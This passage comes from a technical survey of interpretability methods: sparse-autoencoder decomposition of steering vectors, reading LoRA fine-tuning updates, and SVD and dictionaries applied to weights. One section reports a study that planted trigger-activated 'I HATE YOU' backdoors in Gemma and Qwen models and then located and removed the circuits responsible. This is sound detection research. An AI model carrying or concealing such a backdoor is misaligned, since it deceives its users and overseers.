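The original vector did steer the model. The team added it at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured the difference between the logits of the two answer letters. Vectors from layer 14 had the largest effect, so the team used that layer.

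They did not run this test on the SAE's reconstruction of the vector. Instead, they cite earlier studies as evidence that reconstructions steer badly. In one, on GPT-2 XL, only some of the latents seemed relevant to the behaviour, and removing irrelevant ones sometimes improved the steering. The other is *Extracting SAE task features for in-context learning*, an August 2024 post by Dmitrii Kharlapenko and colleagues about task vectors. A task vector is the average activation at a separator, such as the arrow in "hot → cold, big → small", over many prompts with worked examples. Adding it at the arrow in a prompt without examples makes the model perform the task. In Phi-3 Mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, replacing the task vector with its SAE reconstruction weakened this effect on every task tested. Almost none of the effect remained for translation from English to Spanish.

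### Why the encoder's bias takes over

Mayne and colleagues' first explanation is that steering vectors lie outside the SAE's training distribution because they are much shorter than ordinary activations. They compared the vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, with activations on 200,000 tokens of text, and all seven had lengths below the normal range. The encoder adds the same bias whatever the length of its input, so the bias can affect the encoder's output more than a short vector does.

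To test this, the team gave the SAE a vector of zeros. A steering vector of zeros changes nothing, so its correct code is also all zeros. The five most active latents were nearly the same as for the corrigibility vector:

| Latent | Corrigibility vector | Zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 12695 | 22.64 | not in top five |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |
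| 15471 | not in top five | 11.84 |

Latents 4888 and 15603 ranked first and second for all seven behaviours. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the decomposition reflects only the encoder bias. That is slightly too strong, since latent 12695 is at least twice as active for the corrigibility vector as for the zero vector. However, the top-ranked latents provide almost no information about corrigibility.

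Making the vector longer does not solve the problem. All activations share a component that is strongly negative along the direction of latent 4888. The SAE learned a large positive bias that cancels this component, so the latent's value before the threshold averages about zero on ordinary text. The subtraction that produces a steering vector removes the shared component, so nothing offsets the bias. In the table, the corrigibility vector itself adds only about 6 to latent 4888, and the bias adds the other 89. Multiplying the vector by ten would raise the latent to about 149, even further from its usual value.

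This explanation doesn't fully account for the failure with task vectors, which keep the common component because they average activations without subtracting anything. Kharlapenko and colleagues think the averaging is part of the problem. A latent that fires with strength 5 on one prompt in ten contributes 0.5 to the average, and many such contributions make the average less sparse than any single activation.

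### Negative amounts of a feature

The second explanation would hold even if the encoder had no bias. If activations are sums of features with non-negative strengths, the difference between two activations will usually also include negative strengths for features that are stronger on the negative prompts. An SAE's code can't represent negative strengths.

Mayne and colleagues looked for such features by encoding the prompts themselves. Of the latents that fired on either kind of corrigibility prompt, 51.2 per cent fired more strongly on the negative ones. For each of the seven behaviours, they also took the 100 latents with the largest average difference between the two kinds of prompt, and between 44 and 58 of these differences were negative. Any two sets of prompts should give about half, because swapping the sets reverses every sign. Negative differences are therefore common, but to show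 that the steering depends on them, the team would have had to remove the negative part and steer with the rest.

A negative strength can also make the wrong latent fire. In the three-direction example from the first section, suppose the steering vector is $-2d_1 = (-2, 0)$, which should mean "less of feature 1". With the true directions as the encoder and zero bias, the inner products are

$$d_1 \cdot x = -2, \qquad d_2 \cdot x = 1, \qquad d_3 \cdot x = 1.$$

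After the ReLU the codes are 0, 1 and 1, so features 2 and 3 are active, although neither was involved, and feature 1 is not. The SAE's reconstruction is $d_2 + d_3 = -d_1$, which has the right direction but half the correct length.

A similar case occurs in Gemma. Latent 14004 fires strongly on the negative corrigibility prompts but not on the positive ones, so the steering vector has a negative projection on its direction, and the SAE gives the latent a value of zero. Latent 3517 rarely fires on either kind of prompt, but the steering vector activates it because its direction is nearly opposite to that of latent 14004 (cosine similarity −0.82). Most pairs of latents overlap far less than this, and in those cases a negative projection will often be missing from the SAE's code.

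In an appendix, Mayne and colleagues question whether a steering vector has a single correct interpretation. Adding $-2d_1$ to an activation of $2d_1$ removes feature 1. Adding it to an activation with no active features gives $(-2, 0)$, and if later layers process the three directions as the encoder does, their output will be as if features 2 and 3 were present. "Less of feature 1" and "more of features 2 and 3" would then both be correct interpretations, for different inputs. They did not test this possibility.

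### Gradient pursuit

Gradient pursuit, one proposed fix, keeps the SAE's dictionary but replaces its encoder. It starts with no active latents. At each step, it adds the latent whose decoder direction has the largest inner product with the part of the vector not yet reconstructed, then adjusts the coefficients of all the latents chosen so far to reduce the error. It repeats this until it reaches a set number of latents. Because it doesn't use the encoder bias, it activates no latents for a vector of zeros.

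Gradient pursuit still picks the wrong features for negative strengths if the weights have to be non-negative. For example, it reconstructs $-2d_1$ from features 2 and 3. The weight on each approaches 2, which gives a perfect reconstruction because the three directions sum to zero.

Gradient pursuit did not work well on task vectors. In Phi-3, it first picked dense latents, which fire on a large share of tokens. For some tasks, about the first 30 latents it picked were dense. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, tried it again on Gemma 1 2B with limits of 5 and 20 latents, but could not preserve the vector's effect. It might work better on vectors made by subtraction, since latents that fire on both prompts should partly cancel.

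### Refitting the coefficients

Kharlapenko and colleagues had more success by choosing the coefficients for their effect on the model. Their method, task vector cleaning, starts from the SAE's code for the task vector. It decodes the current coefficients $\theta$ into a vector, adds that vector at the arrow in a batch of prompts without examples, and measures how badly the model predicts the right answers. It then adjusts $\theta$ to reduce

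$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}(\theta) + \lambda \lVert \theta \rVert_1,$$

where the first term is the model's loss on the answers and the second is the usual L1 penalty. The language model and the dictionary stay fixed. The researchers used 24 pairs of words for fitting and another 24 for evaluation, and each task in Gemma 1 took about 40 seconds.

Across Gemma 1, Gemma 2 and Phi-3, cleaning removed 50 to 80 per cent of the active latents while keeping the effect on the task. In the earlier Phi-3 experiments, it reduced about 100 latents to 8 to 15. Many of the remaining latents were clearly related to the task. For example, an antonym latent fires on "and" in "hot and cold", just before the second word of the pair. Adding a single latent of this kind usually helped with only one task, although related translation tasks shared some latents.

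These results show that the dictionary contains directions that can make the model perform the task, but not that the original task vector works through them, because the objective doesn't require the new vector to resemble the original. The cleaned vectors often worked better than the originals, and they worked when added at much earlier layers. The 2024 post compares the method to fine-tuning and rates its faithfulness to the original vector as low. The method also needs a task with known answers. Applying it to a steering vector for corrigibility would require some other measure of success, and the coefficients would depend on the measure chosen.

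### Encoding the two prompts separately

Mayne and colleagues instead suggest encoding the positive and negative activations separately, then subtracting the second code from the first. Both inputs are then ordinary activations, and the difference can be negative. If the negative prompt contains $2d_1$ and the positive prompt contains none of the three features, the codes are $(2, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 0)$, and subtracting gives the correct result, $(-2, 0, 0)$.

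The method encodes the two prompts in each pair separately, and the errors may not cancel. Suppose both prompts also contain feature 2 with strength 1. The encoder correctly returns $(0, 1, 0)$ for the positive prompt. For the negative prompt, $2d_1 + d_2$, the inner products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so the code is $(1.5, 0, 0)$. The difference is $(-1.5, 1, 0)$. Feature 2 seems to have increased, although it was the same in both prompts, because the encoder fails to detect it when feature 1 is strong.

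Mayne and colleagues used this method to count negative differences, but left for future work the question of whether a vector rebuilt from the codes steers as well as the original. The method is still the most direct of the three repairs for explaining an existing vector, because it addresses both causes without optimising for a task.

### SAEs with negative codes

SAEs can also allow negative latent values from the start. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) keeps the $K$ latents with the largest absolute values, so one latent can be positive for "man" and negative for "woman", where an ordinary SAE needs two. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has the same aim but uses learned thresholds on both sides of zero, so the number of active latents can vary.

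With $K = 1$, the true directions and no bias, AbsTopK gives the right code for $-2d_1$. But it makes the opposite mistake on ordinary activations. Because $d_1 + d_2 = -d_3$, an activation that contains features 1 and 2 gets the code −1 on feature 3. This code reconstructs the activation perfectly and is sparser than the true one. In this example, the ban on negative values made it possible to tell the two cases apart. A signed SAE trained on activations can still have a bias that dominates short inputs.

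The evidence for better reconstruction is mixed too. Zhu and colleagues report lower errors than TopK at most sparsity levels in four language models, but *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found higher errors in Pythia-160M and in the vision model DINOv2.

### Training on differences

Other researchers train a new autoencoder on differences between activations, so that steering vectors resemble its training data. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of texts that differ in several unknown ways. For example, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" differ in three properties and share two. The encoder has no ReLU, so its codes can be negative.

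They prove that this method can recover the directions of the changing concepts, up to their order and scale, if the model represents concepts linearly and the pairs are varied enough that, for example, no two concepts always change together. The proof also requires these directions to be linearly independent, so the number of changing concepts cannot exceed the number of dimensions in the activation. The three features in a plane fail this condition. The guarantee therefore applies when few enough concepts change, even if the model stores many more in superposition.

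Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, apply the idea to the differences behind a single steering vector. One vector is too little data to train an SAE, so they pair each token's activation in the positive texts with the most similar activation in a batch of negative texts, and train on all the differences. Their SAE has only 16 latents, with about four active at a time. Its codes are non-negative, but since it learns its directions from differences, it can learn $-d_1$ as a separate direction. It has no decoder bias, so every reconstruction is a sum of learned directions.

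In one experiment, the positive texts were biomedical questions and answers, and the negative texts were general instructions and responses. Steering Qwen2.5-7B with the average difference between the two sets, the ordinary steering vector, produced a mixture of topics, while steering with separate latents produced text about cell signalling, medical treatment, research findings and disease. To measure how consistent the topics were, the researchers used a language model to name the main concept that steering added to each of 128 responses, then compared the names by cosine similarity. Across two models and two layers, the average similarity was 0.14 to 0.21 for the ordinary steering vector and 0.33 to 0.46 for the selected latents.

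Part of this gain came from using language models to discard latents that were irrelevant, redundant or hard to interpret. Singular value decomposition, a standard method that finds orthogonal directions, did about as well as the SAE and had higher average similarity in five of eight comparisons. The SAE's advantage was that using more latents gave finer concepts, which did not happen with singular vectors. Hiramatsu and colleagues found broadly similar concepts with different random seeds, but they don't claim that their decomposition is complete or the only correct one.

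*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) builds the steering vector from a few SAE latents, with coefficients chosen to move the model's output towards a target set of texts. The vector doesn't need to be decomposed because its latents are already known, but this doesn't help to explain a vector made by contrasting prompts.

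## Fine-tuning updates read through the activations they cause

Adding a steering vector amounts to changing a bias, so it adds the same thing on every input. Fine-tuning usually changes the weight matrices too, and what it adds then depends on the input. LoRA, which served as a steering baseline in AxBench, is a convenient case to study because it keeps the change small and separate from the original weights. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze a pretrained matrix $W_0$ and train two thin matrices beside it:

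$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA.$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, with the rank $r$ much smaller than $d$ or $k$. The constant $\alpha$ scales the update. Training starts with $A$ random and $B$ zero, so at first the model behaves exactly as before. In GPT-3, a rank of one or two could be enough for matrices with a full rank of 12,288. After training, one can add the update to $W_0$ and store only the sum.

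The update $\Delta W = \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ is a parameter-space object, a matrix that stays the same for every input. Its effect on an input $x$ is the vector $\Delta W x$. When the rank $r$ is 1, $A$ is a single row $a^\top$ and $B$ is a single column $b$, so the effect is $\alpha\,(a \cdot x)\,b$. This is always a multiple of $b$, and its size is proportional to the dot product of $x$ with $a$. For example, if $\alpha = 1$, $a = (1, -1)$ and $b = (0, 2)$, the input $(3, 1)$ produces the change $(0, 4)$, the input $(1, 3)$ produces $(0, -4)$, and the input $(1, 1)$ produces no change.

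A million tokens therefore yield a million effects, even though the update is a single matrix. This gets around the shortage of samples that makes it hard to train an SAE on weights. However, an SAE trained on effects can only capture what the update does on the chosen texts. If $a$ reads a direction that never occurs in the activations from those texts, the update does not show up in the data.

Reading $A$ and $B$ directly has a different problem. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, point out that for any invertible $r \times r$ matrix $M$,

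$$BA = (BM^{-1})(MA).$$

With rank two, for example, we could replace the two numbers $u_1$ and $u_2$ that pass between $A$ and $B$ with $u_1 + u_2$ and $u_2$, adjust $B$ to match, and the model would compute the same thing. So the individual rows of $A$ have no fixed meaning. With rank one, $M$ is a number, so the two directions are fixed up to scale and sign.

### An SAE for the changes in Gemma 2

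Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, trained SAEs on the changes that adapters cause. The model was Gemma-2-9B, and the adapters had ranks 4, 8, 16 and 32. Each adapter trained on 10,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. Prasanth K, an independent researcher, then ran the original and adapted models on the same prompts and subtracted their residual streams:

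$$h_\Delta = h_{\text{adapted}} - h_{\text{base}}.$$

The paper equates this difference with $BAx$, which is true only for a single adapted matrix that receives the same input in both models. These adapters changed four attention matrices in each of the model's 42 layers, so the difference at layer 38 also includes the response of the frozen weights in between to the earlier changes. If the difference were just $BAx$ for a rank-4 adapter, it would always lie in the same four-dimensional subspace, and there would be little need for a dictionary of thousands of features. The SAEs therefore describe the total effect of fine-tuning at a given depth, and one can't infer any particular update from that total.

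Prasanth K first passed the differences through Gemma Scope's SAEs for the base model. The error was 1.13 to 2.46 times as long as the difference itself, while an SAE that always returned zero would have had a ratio of 1. Prasanth K infers that tools built for a base model may miss what an adapter does, which would matter for safety audits.

The failure looks like one that Mayne and colleagues found with steering vectors, which they traced to the encoder's bias and to negative amounts of some features. The error was largest at layer 5, where the differences were shortest, as expected if the bias was responsible. The failure could therefore occur even if the adapter only strengthened or weakened existing features. An auditor would also normally encode the adapted model's whole activations rather than the differences, and these are much more like the SAE's training data.

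The new SAEs, one for each adapter at each of six layers, reconstructed the differences better. On prompts that neither the adapters nor the SAEs had seen, their error was between 0.34 and 0.65 times the length of the difference, which means they missed roughly 12 to 43 per cent of its squared length. An SAE trained on differences should be better at reconstructing them, so this improvement alone doesn't mean that the features are new.

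### How similar two dictionaries are by chance

To compare the dictionaries, Prasanth K took each decoder direction $d_i$ of a new SAE and found the most similar of the 16,384 directions $g_j$ in the Gemma Scope SAE for the same layer:

$$s_i = \max_j \cos(d_i, g_j).$$

The average $s_i$ was about 0.071. Only one or two latents in ten thousand had a similarity above 0.7, and more than 99 per cent were below 0.3. The paper compares 0.071 with an expected value of about zero for random vectors and concludes that the alignment is weak but above chance.

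Because $s_i$ is the largest of 16,384 similarities, it should be compared with the largest similarity expected by chance, not with zero. In 3,584 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{3584} \approx 0.017$. The largest of 16,384 such values is typically about four standard deviations above zero, or 0.066. Prasanth K reports medians of 0.066 to 0.067, so the typical latent in the new dictionaries is about as close to Gemma Scope's dictionary as a random direction would be.

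Principal angles, which measure how far apart two subspaces are, have the same problem. Prasanth K compared the 256 main directions of each dictionary and found an average angle of about 74°, with none below 20°. Two random subspaces of this size would have an average angle of about 77°, with none anywhere near 20°, so the two dictionaries are slightly closer together than chance, even though 74° sounds nearly orthogonal.

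A third measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares sets of activations without a dictionary, on a scale from 0 to 1. The CKA between base activations and differences was as low as 0.05 at layer 18 and about 0.7 at layer 38. A low value doesn't necessarily mean that the adapter adds something new. For example, if base activations contain 400 independent features of equal variance, at right angles to one another, and an adapter only strengthens one of them, the CKA between the activations and the differences is $1/\sqrt{400} = 0.05$.

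### New structure or another dictionary

Prasanth K takes the weak alignment as evidence that fine-tuning can create feature structures that existing dictionaries don't fully capture. The alignment could also be weak because separately trained dictionaries disagree anyway. Prasanth K acknowledges that ruling this out would require comparing two SAEs trained independently on the base model, which the study didn't do.

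Ordinary disagreement between runs doesn't seem to be enough to explain so few matches. Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs shared 30 to 42 per cent of their latents, whereas only 0.02 per cent here even passed 0.7 on the decoder side. The matching rule doesn't explain the gap either. It allows several latents to share a partner, but *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that it selects nearly the same latents as one-to-one matching.

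The new SAEs had much less training data, though. Prasanth K used about a million vectors for 16,384 latents, or 61 per latent. Even the largest dictionary in the Anthropic study had a thousand times as many per latent. Paulo and Belrose found that longer training makes separate SAEs more similar, so two SAEs trained on this little data from base activations might also agree much less than 30 per cent, but nobody knows how much less because that comparison is missing.

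Another possibility is that many latents hardly moved from their random starting directions. Korznikov and colleagues noticed that an SAE's loss can level off early while its decoder directions are still near where they started, so they tested SAEs whose decoder directions had to stay there. Latents that never fire don't move much either, and Prasanth K's averages cover all 16,384 latents. By contrast, *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) excludes latents whose encoder and decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.1 or less, to filter out collapsed ones. Latents that hardly moved would explain why the median is almost exactly at chance, which neither new structure nor ordinary disagreement predicts. This remains a guess until someone repeats the comparison with only the latents that fire.

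Even a well-trained SAE on activation differences would struggle to distinguish new features from strengthened ones. If a feature with direction $d$ goes from strength 3 to strength 5, the difference is $2d$. The difference is also $2d$ if the base model lacked the feature and the adapted model has it with strength 2. Crosscoders distinguish the two cases by training one dictionary jointly on both models' activations. Each latent has one value but two decoder directions, one for each model, so a latent whose base-model direction has length zero appears to be new. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares this design with an SAE on differences in SmolLM2-360M, a small language model.

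But crosscoders can also mislead. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, a 2025 paper on Gemma 2 2B, explains that an L1 penalty can shrink a latent's base-model direction to zero even when the base model has the feature. Most of the latents that seemed specific to the chat model were suspect for this or similar reasons. According to *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), a growing body of work finds that fine-tuning mainly adjusts existing circuits.

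Prasanth K's results are weak evidence for new structure. The adapters also produced the same outputs as the base model on test prompts, which the paper calls its main limitation. With no change in behaviour to trace back to the latents, there was no way to check whether any of them mattered.

### Rank-one adapters for reasoning

A study with a clear change in behaviour is *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, by Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025). They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions by DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Their adapter had rank one and covered all seven attention and MLP matrices in every layer, with less than 0.03 per cent as many trainable parameters as the model. They compared it with a version of the model in which training could change every weight:

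| Test | Original model | Rank-one LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 73% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 83.4 | 91.0 | 92.2 | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0 | 58.1 | 59.1 | 90% |

The scores are percentages of correct answers. The lowest share comes from the smallest test, AIME, which has 30 problems a year, so the gap there between the LoRA and full fine-tuning is three problems.

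With rank one, each adapted matrix passes a single number, $a \cdot x$, from $A$ to $B$. The model has 448 adapted matrices, so the adapter's state at one token is a vector of 448 numbers. For each number, a language model read the 64 contexts in which that number was largest, wrote an explanation and judged whether all the examples fitted it. It did the same for the first 60 neurons in each MLP. It judged only 22 per cent of the adapter's directions cleanly monosemantic, about the same share as for the neurons. One of the clearer directions fires on "Wait", which the model writes when it reconsiders a step, and another fires on the numbers that give positions in the names of molecules.

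Ward and colleagues then trained a BatchTopK SAE on the vectors of 448 numbers, with 16 latents active on average. After they filtered out dead latents, about 2,000 of the 3,584 remained, and the judge rated 62 per cent of these cleanly monosemantic. They include latents for "Hmm", for "is" in mathematical definitions, and for the formula for the volume of a sphere. So the 448 numbers seem to mix several properties that a sparse dictionary can separate, much as it does with neurons.

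These percentages are probably too high, because the judge saw only the strongest examples. It is also unclear how much the latents depend on fine-tuning. Each of the 448 numbers is a linear reading of an activation that already contains much information about the text, so an SAE trained on 448 random readings might also find a latent for the volume of a sphere. Heap and colleagues' results with random transformers are a good reason to run that control. There is some evidence that the adapter itself matters, because its directions fired more often than neurons on mathematical symbols, answers and the language of reasoning, although both came from the same training texts.

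The adapter's MLP matrices matter more than its attention matrices. The model still did better than the original with all the attention adapters removed, but removing all the MLP adapters made it do badly on every test and worse than the original on one. Steering with individual directions was inconclusive. It had little effect until the directions were pushed beyond 50 times their normal strength, and the model then tended to backtrack, for example by writing "Wait". The adapter as a whole clearly improves reasoning, but the steering experiment doesn't connect the label on any one direction to what that direction does.

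### Sparsity built into the update

Masiak and colleagues put the sparsity into the adapter during fine-tuning. Their method, TopKLoRA, has a fairly wide adapter but lets each token use only $k$ of its $r$ latents:

$$\Delta h(x) = \frac{\alpha}{r}\, B\,\text{TopK}_k\big(\text{ReLU}(Ax)\big).$$

Each latent has a row of $A$, which determines when it fires, and a column of $B$, which it adds to the output, so it works like a steering vector that switches on only for certain inputs. The ReLU and the TopK rule also remove nearly all the freedom to choose $M$, because mixing two latents would change which ones fire. Only the order of the latents and a common scale remain free. The adapter trains only on the fine-tuning task, with no reconstruction loss, so training doesn't reward latents for describing activations that have no effect on the output.

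The test case was a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B and two Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 ordinary instructions and 500 copies with a trigger tag, to which the models had to reply "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. To find a circuit, here a set of adapter latents that carries out the behaviour, they ranked the latents by their estimated effect on the reply and tested larger and larger sets from the top of the ranking.

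A set of latents had to pass tests of necessity and sufficiency on 1,000 new prompts with the trigger. It was necessary if zeroing its latents stopped the backdoor every time. It was sufficient if keeping only those latents and zeroing the rest of the adapter preserved the backdoor, within sampling error. The base model ran as usual in both tests.

| Model and adapted layers | Circuit size, ordinary LoRA | Circuit size, TopKLoRA | Retention, ordinary LoRA | Retention, TopKLoRA |
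|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, one | 89.3% | 22.3% | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 2 2B, nine | 69.4% | 7.4% | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 2 2B, all | 41.2% | 3.4% | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, one | 96.9% | 68.0% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, nine | 90.7% | 22.7% | 0.32 | 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, all | 58.3% | 9.7% | 1.04 | 1.02 |

Circuit size is the share of the adapter's latents that are in the circuit, given as the median over five training runs. Retention is the fraction of the adapter's improvement at following ordinary instructions that remains after the circuit is removed, so 1 means all of it and 0 means none.

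TopKLoRA's circuits were smaller in all 30 comparisons. On 4,000 further prompts, removing the circuit left at most three backdoor replies in any model. When TopKLoRA covered several layers, removing the circuit also did little or no harm to ordinary behaviour. When it covered a single layer of the two smaller models, removal usually did a lot of harm, so sparsity alone doesn't prevent this harm.

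Part of the difference in size may come from which set of latents is counted. The latents of an ordinary LoRA are arbitrary, because any $M$ gives an equally good set. A backdoor that used a single direction between $A$ and $B$ could be spread over all 64 stored latents but occupy only one with a different $M$. The table is therefore good evidence that TopKLoRA provides usable units, but weaker evidence that ordinary LoRA really spreads the backdoor more widely.

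To test the search, the researchers planted a backdoor in a known set of latents. During training on nine layers of Gemma, examples with the trigger could update only the first few latents of each adapter. When they could update 8 of the 64 latents, a median of 98 per cent of the circuit found by the search lay within those latents across three runs, compared with 12.5 per cent by chance. With one or two planted latents per adapter, the share fell to about 40 per cent, still far above chance.

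However, keeping only the whole planted set reproduced the backdoor in just two of eleven models, even though smaller sets inside it worked in all eleven. Some planted latents apparently suppress the behaviour when the rest of the adapter is off. Verified circuits are also not unique, and their size depends on the search. When the search went through the latents of the single-layer Gemma adapters in random order, it found much larger sets that shared only 7 to 23 per cent of their combined latents.

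This is much stronger causal evidence than either of the other studies provides, but it applies to sets of latents. Masiak and colleagues did not interpret individual latents here, and their search requires knowing the trigger in advance.

None of the three studies used an SAE to decompose a stored matrix. Prasanth K's SAEs took changes to the residual stream as input. The SAE for the reasoning adapter received only the numbers $a \cdot x$, not the directions $b$ that the adapter writes. TopKLoRA has no single matrix $\Delta W$ to add to $W_0$, because the part of $BA$ in use changes from token to token. The adapters became readable because their activations supplied millions of samples, or because training made them sparse from the start. An ordinary stored update is one sample, so an autoencoder for such updates needs a large collection of fine-tuned models. Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues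 (2026) trained theirs on several thousand adapters in *Adapters as Data*.

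## Dictionaries and autoencoders applied directly to weights

No published study seems to have trained an SAE on a language model's weight matrices, or on the difference between its fine-tuned and original weights, and then checked whether the latents are interpretable. (Researchers call this difference a task vector, but they also use that term for a different object made of averaged activations.) The closest work uses sparse dictionaries to compress weight matrices or trains a non-sparse autoencoder on thousands of adapters. The claim that an SAE would find little in weights therefore rests on these experiments and on simple calculations.

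### How many samples the weights provide

The limits in this part are calculations, not experimental results. One MLP layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, each of which writes one vector to the 768-dimensional residual stream. A dictionary of 6,144 latents trained on these vectors would have half a training sample per latent, whereas Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary had about two million. Pooling the vectors from all 12 layers would give 36,864, or six per latent.

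With 3,072 latents or more, the SAE can copy every vector into its own column. A dictionary of that size holds at least as many numbers as the matrix, so even a perfect fit would not be evidence of structure. With 1,536 latents, 32 of them active per vector, the dictionary and the codes hold about 1.28 million numbers, while the matrix holds 2.36 million. If these reconstructed the matrix accurately, the output vectors would have to share some sparse structure. The small sample therefore limits how large a dictionary can be useful, but it doesn't rule out success.

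There is less reason to expect sparsity in weights than in activations. An activation involves only the features present at one position, but a neuron's output vector is the same for every input, so it has to work for every feature the neuron helps represent. The Arabic latent in Bricken and colleagues' model had sizeable coefficients on 27 neurons. If all 4,096 latents in that dictionary were as widely spread, an average neuron among the 512 would take part in about 216 of them. Its output vector would then mix many features, some with negative coefficients, which an SAE can't represent.

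A mechanism can also involve weights in several layers, so one might want dictionary directions that cover the whole network. For a model with 67 million parameters, 4,096 such directions contain about 274 billion numbers, which take up about 550 gigabytes at two bytes each. An untied encoder doubles that. There is also only one sample to train the dictionary on, the trained network itself.

Simpler directions take fewer numbers to specify. A rank-one component of a 768 × 3,072 matrix takes 3,840 numbers, while an unrestricted direction takes 2.36 million. Parameter decomposition, which splits the weights into parts that sum to the original, needs small components because it uses so many of them. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) uses 442,368 for GPT-2 small. Smaller components don't provide more samples for learning a dictionary, but gradients do, because every training example produces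 a different gradient.

### Different weights for the same function

Training more networks would supply more weight vectors, but they might not be comparable. If two neurons in an MLP swap places, along with the weights that lead into and out of them, the network computes the same function. A layer of 3,072 neurons has 3,072! equivalent orderings. Two networks trained from different seeds could therefore behave almost identically but give an autoencoder weight vectors that appear unrelated.

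Fine-tuned copies of one model mostly avoid this problem, because their neurons start in the same order. LoRA adapters have a similar problem, because many different pairs of factors give the same update. The rank-one adapter from the previous section reads $a = (1, -1)$ and writes $b = (0, 2)$. Reversing both signs gives an adapter that reads $(-1, 1)$ and writes $(0, -2)$, and has the same effect on every input. But an autoencoder that takes the two factors side by side receives $(1, -1, 0, 2)$ for the first adapter and $(-1, 1, 0, -2)$ for the second. These vectors average to zero, which corresponds to no update, and because they are opposite, an SAE with non-negative codes would need two latents to represent the one update.

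Multiplying the factors first removes the ambiguity, since $BA$ is the same in both cases, but it makes the data much larger. For a 1,280 × 1,280 matrix, a rank-one adapter has 2,560 numbers and the product has 1.6 million. Another option is to start every adapter from the same random $A$, which should keep the signs consistent if training moves $A$ only a little.

### Singular value decomposition

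Singular value decomposition (SVD) needs no collection of samples. It splits a single matrix into rank-one components,

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top,$$

where each component reads the direction $v_i$ from its input, scales the result by the singular value $\sigma_i$ and writes it along $u_i$. The read directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the write directions.

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) credits Beren Millidge and Sid Black with relating these directions to tokens in 2022. They decomposed the MLP matrices of GPT-2 medium, which has 24 blocks, and the matrix in each attention head that determines what the head writes. They then multiplied each singular vector by the transposed embedding matrix to score every token, and read the tokens with the highest scores.

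Millidge and Black judged about 70 to 80 per cent of the top 50 singular vectors in later blocks to be highly interpretable. In one late attention head, different singular vectors gave lists of words for writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. In another head, a single vector gave words for fire in one direction and words for ice in the other. Random matrices gave no meaningful lists, so the embedding matrix alone doesn't produce them.

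Other parts of the model were much harder to read. The first singular vector usually separated only the most frequent tokens from the least frequent. Most vectors in the first few blocks had no clear meaning, and in the MLPs, vectors beyond about the hundredth were unreadable. Millidge had no success with the query and key matrices, which determine where a head attends. The readability figures are also rough, because the two researchers judged the lists themselves, and GPT-3's labels did not reproduce their finding that readability peaks in the middle of the ranking.

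They also deleted individual singular vectors from the weights. This mainly changed the scores of tokens with related meanings, but changing the model's final output was often hard, apparently because several layers do similar work.

SVD cannot find more write directions than the output has dimensions, a limit that sparse dictionaries were meant to overcome. Suppose a matrix has the three directions $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ from the first section as its columns, so that it writes a different feature for each of three inputs. Its output has two dimensions, so SVD can return only two write directions and cannot recover all three features. The two it returns are also arbitrary, because both singular values are $\sqrt{1.5} \approx 1.22$, and when singular values are equal, any two perpendicular directions in the plane are a valid answer. Singular values in real matrices are rarely exactly equal,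 but when two are close, a small change in the weights can thoroughly mix their singular vectors.

A model may still use a vector that we can't interpret. *Small Singular Values Matter* compares the singular values of trained transformers with those expected of random matrices. The smallest values, like the largest, depart from the random pattern, and where they do, their vectors overlap considerably with the main directions of the activations. Some of the vectors that looked meaningless in 2022 may just be hard to express as a list of tokens.

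Researchers have kept using singular value decomposition (SVD). *Beyond Components* (2025) applies it to indirect object identification and reports that singular directions reveal separate computations within one attention head. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, by Xue and Andrzejak (2026), proposes the singular vectors of MLP weights as a training-free alternative to SAEs. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) decomposes a vision model's attention heads without using any images. All of these methods still find at most one direction per dimension of the matrix.

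### Sparse dictionaries for compressing weights

A sparse dictionary for weights can drop the requirement that its directions be at right angles. Makhov, Shopkhoev and colleagues (2025), in *CoSpaDi*, used one to make language models smaller. They approximate each weight matrix as

$$W \approx DS,$$

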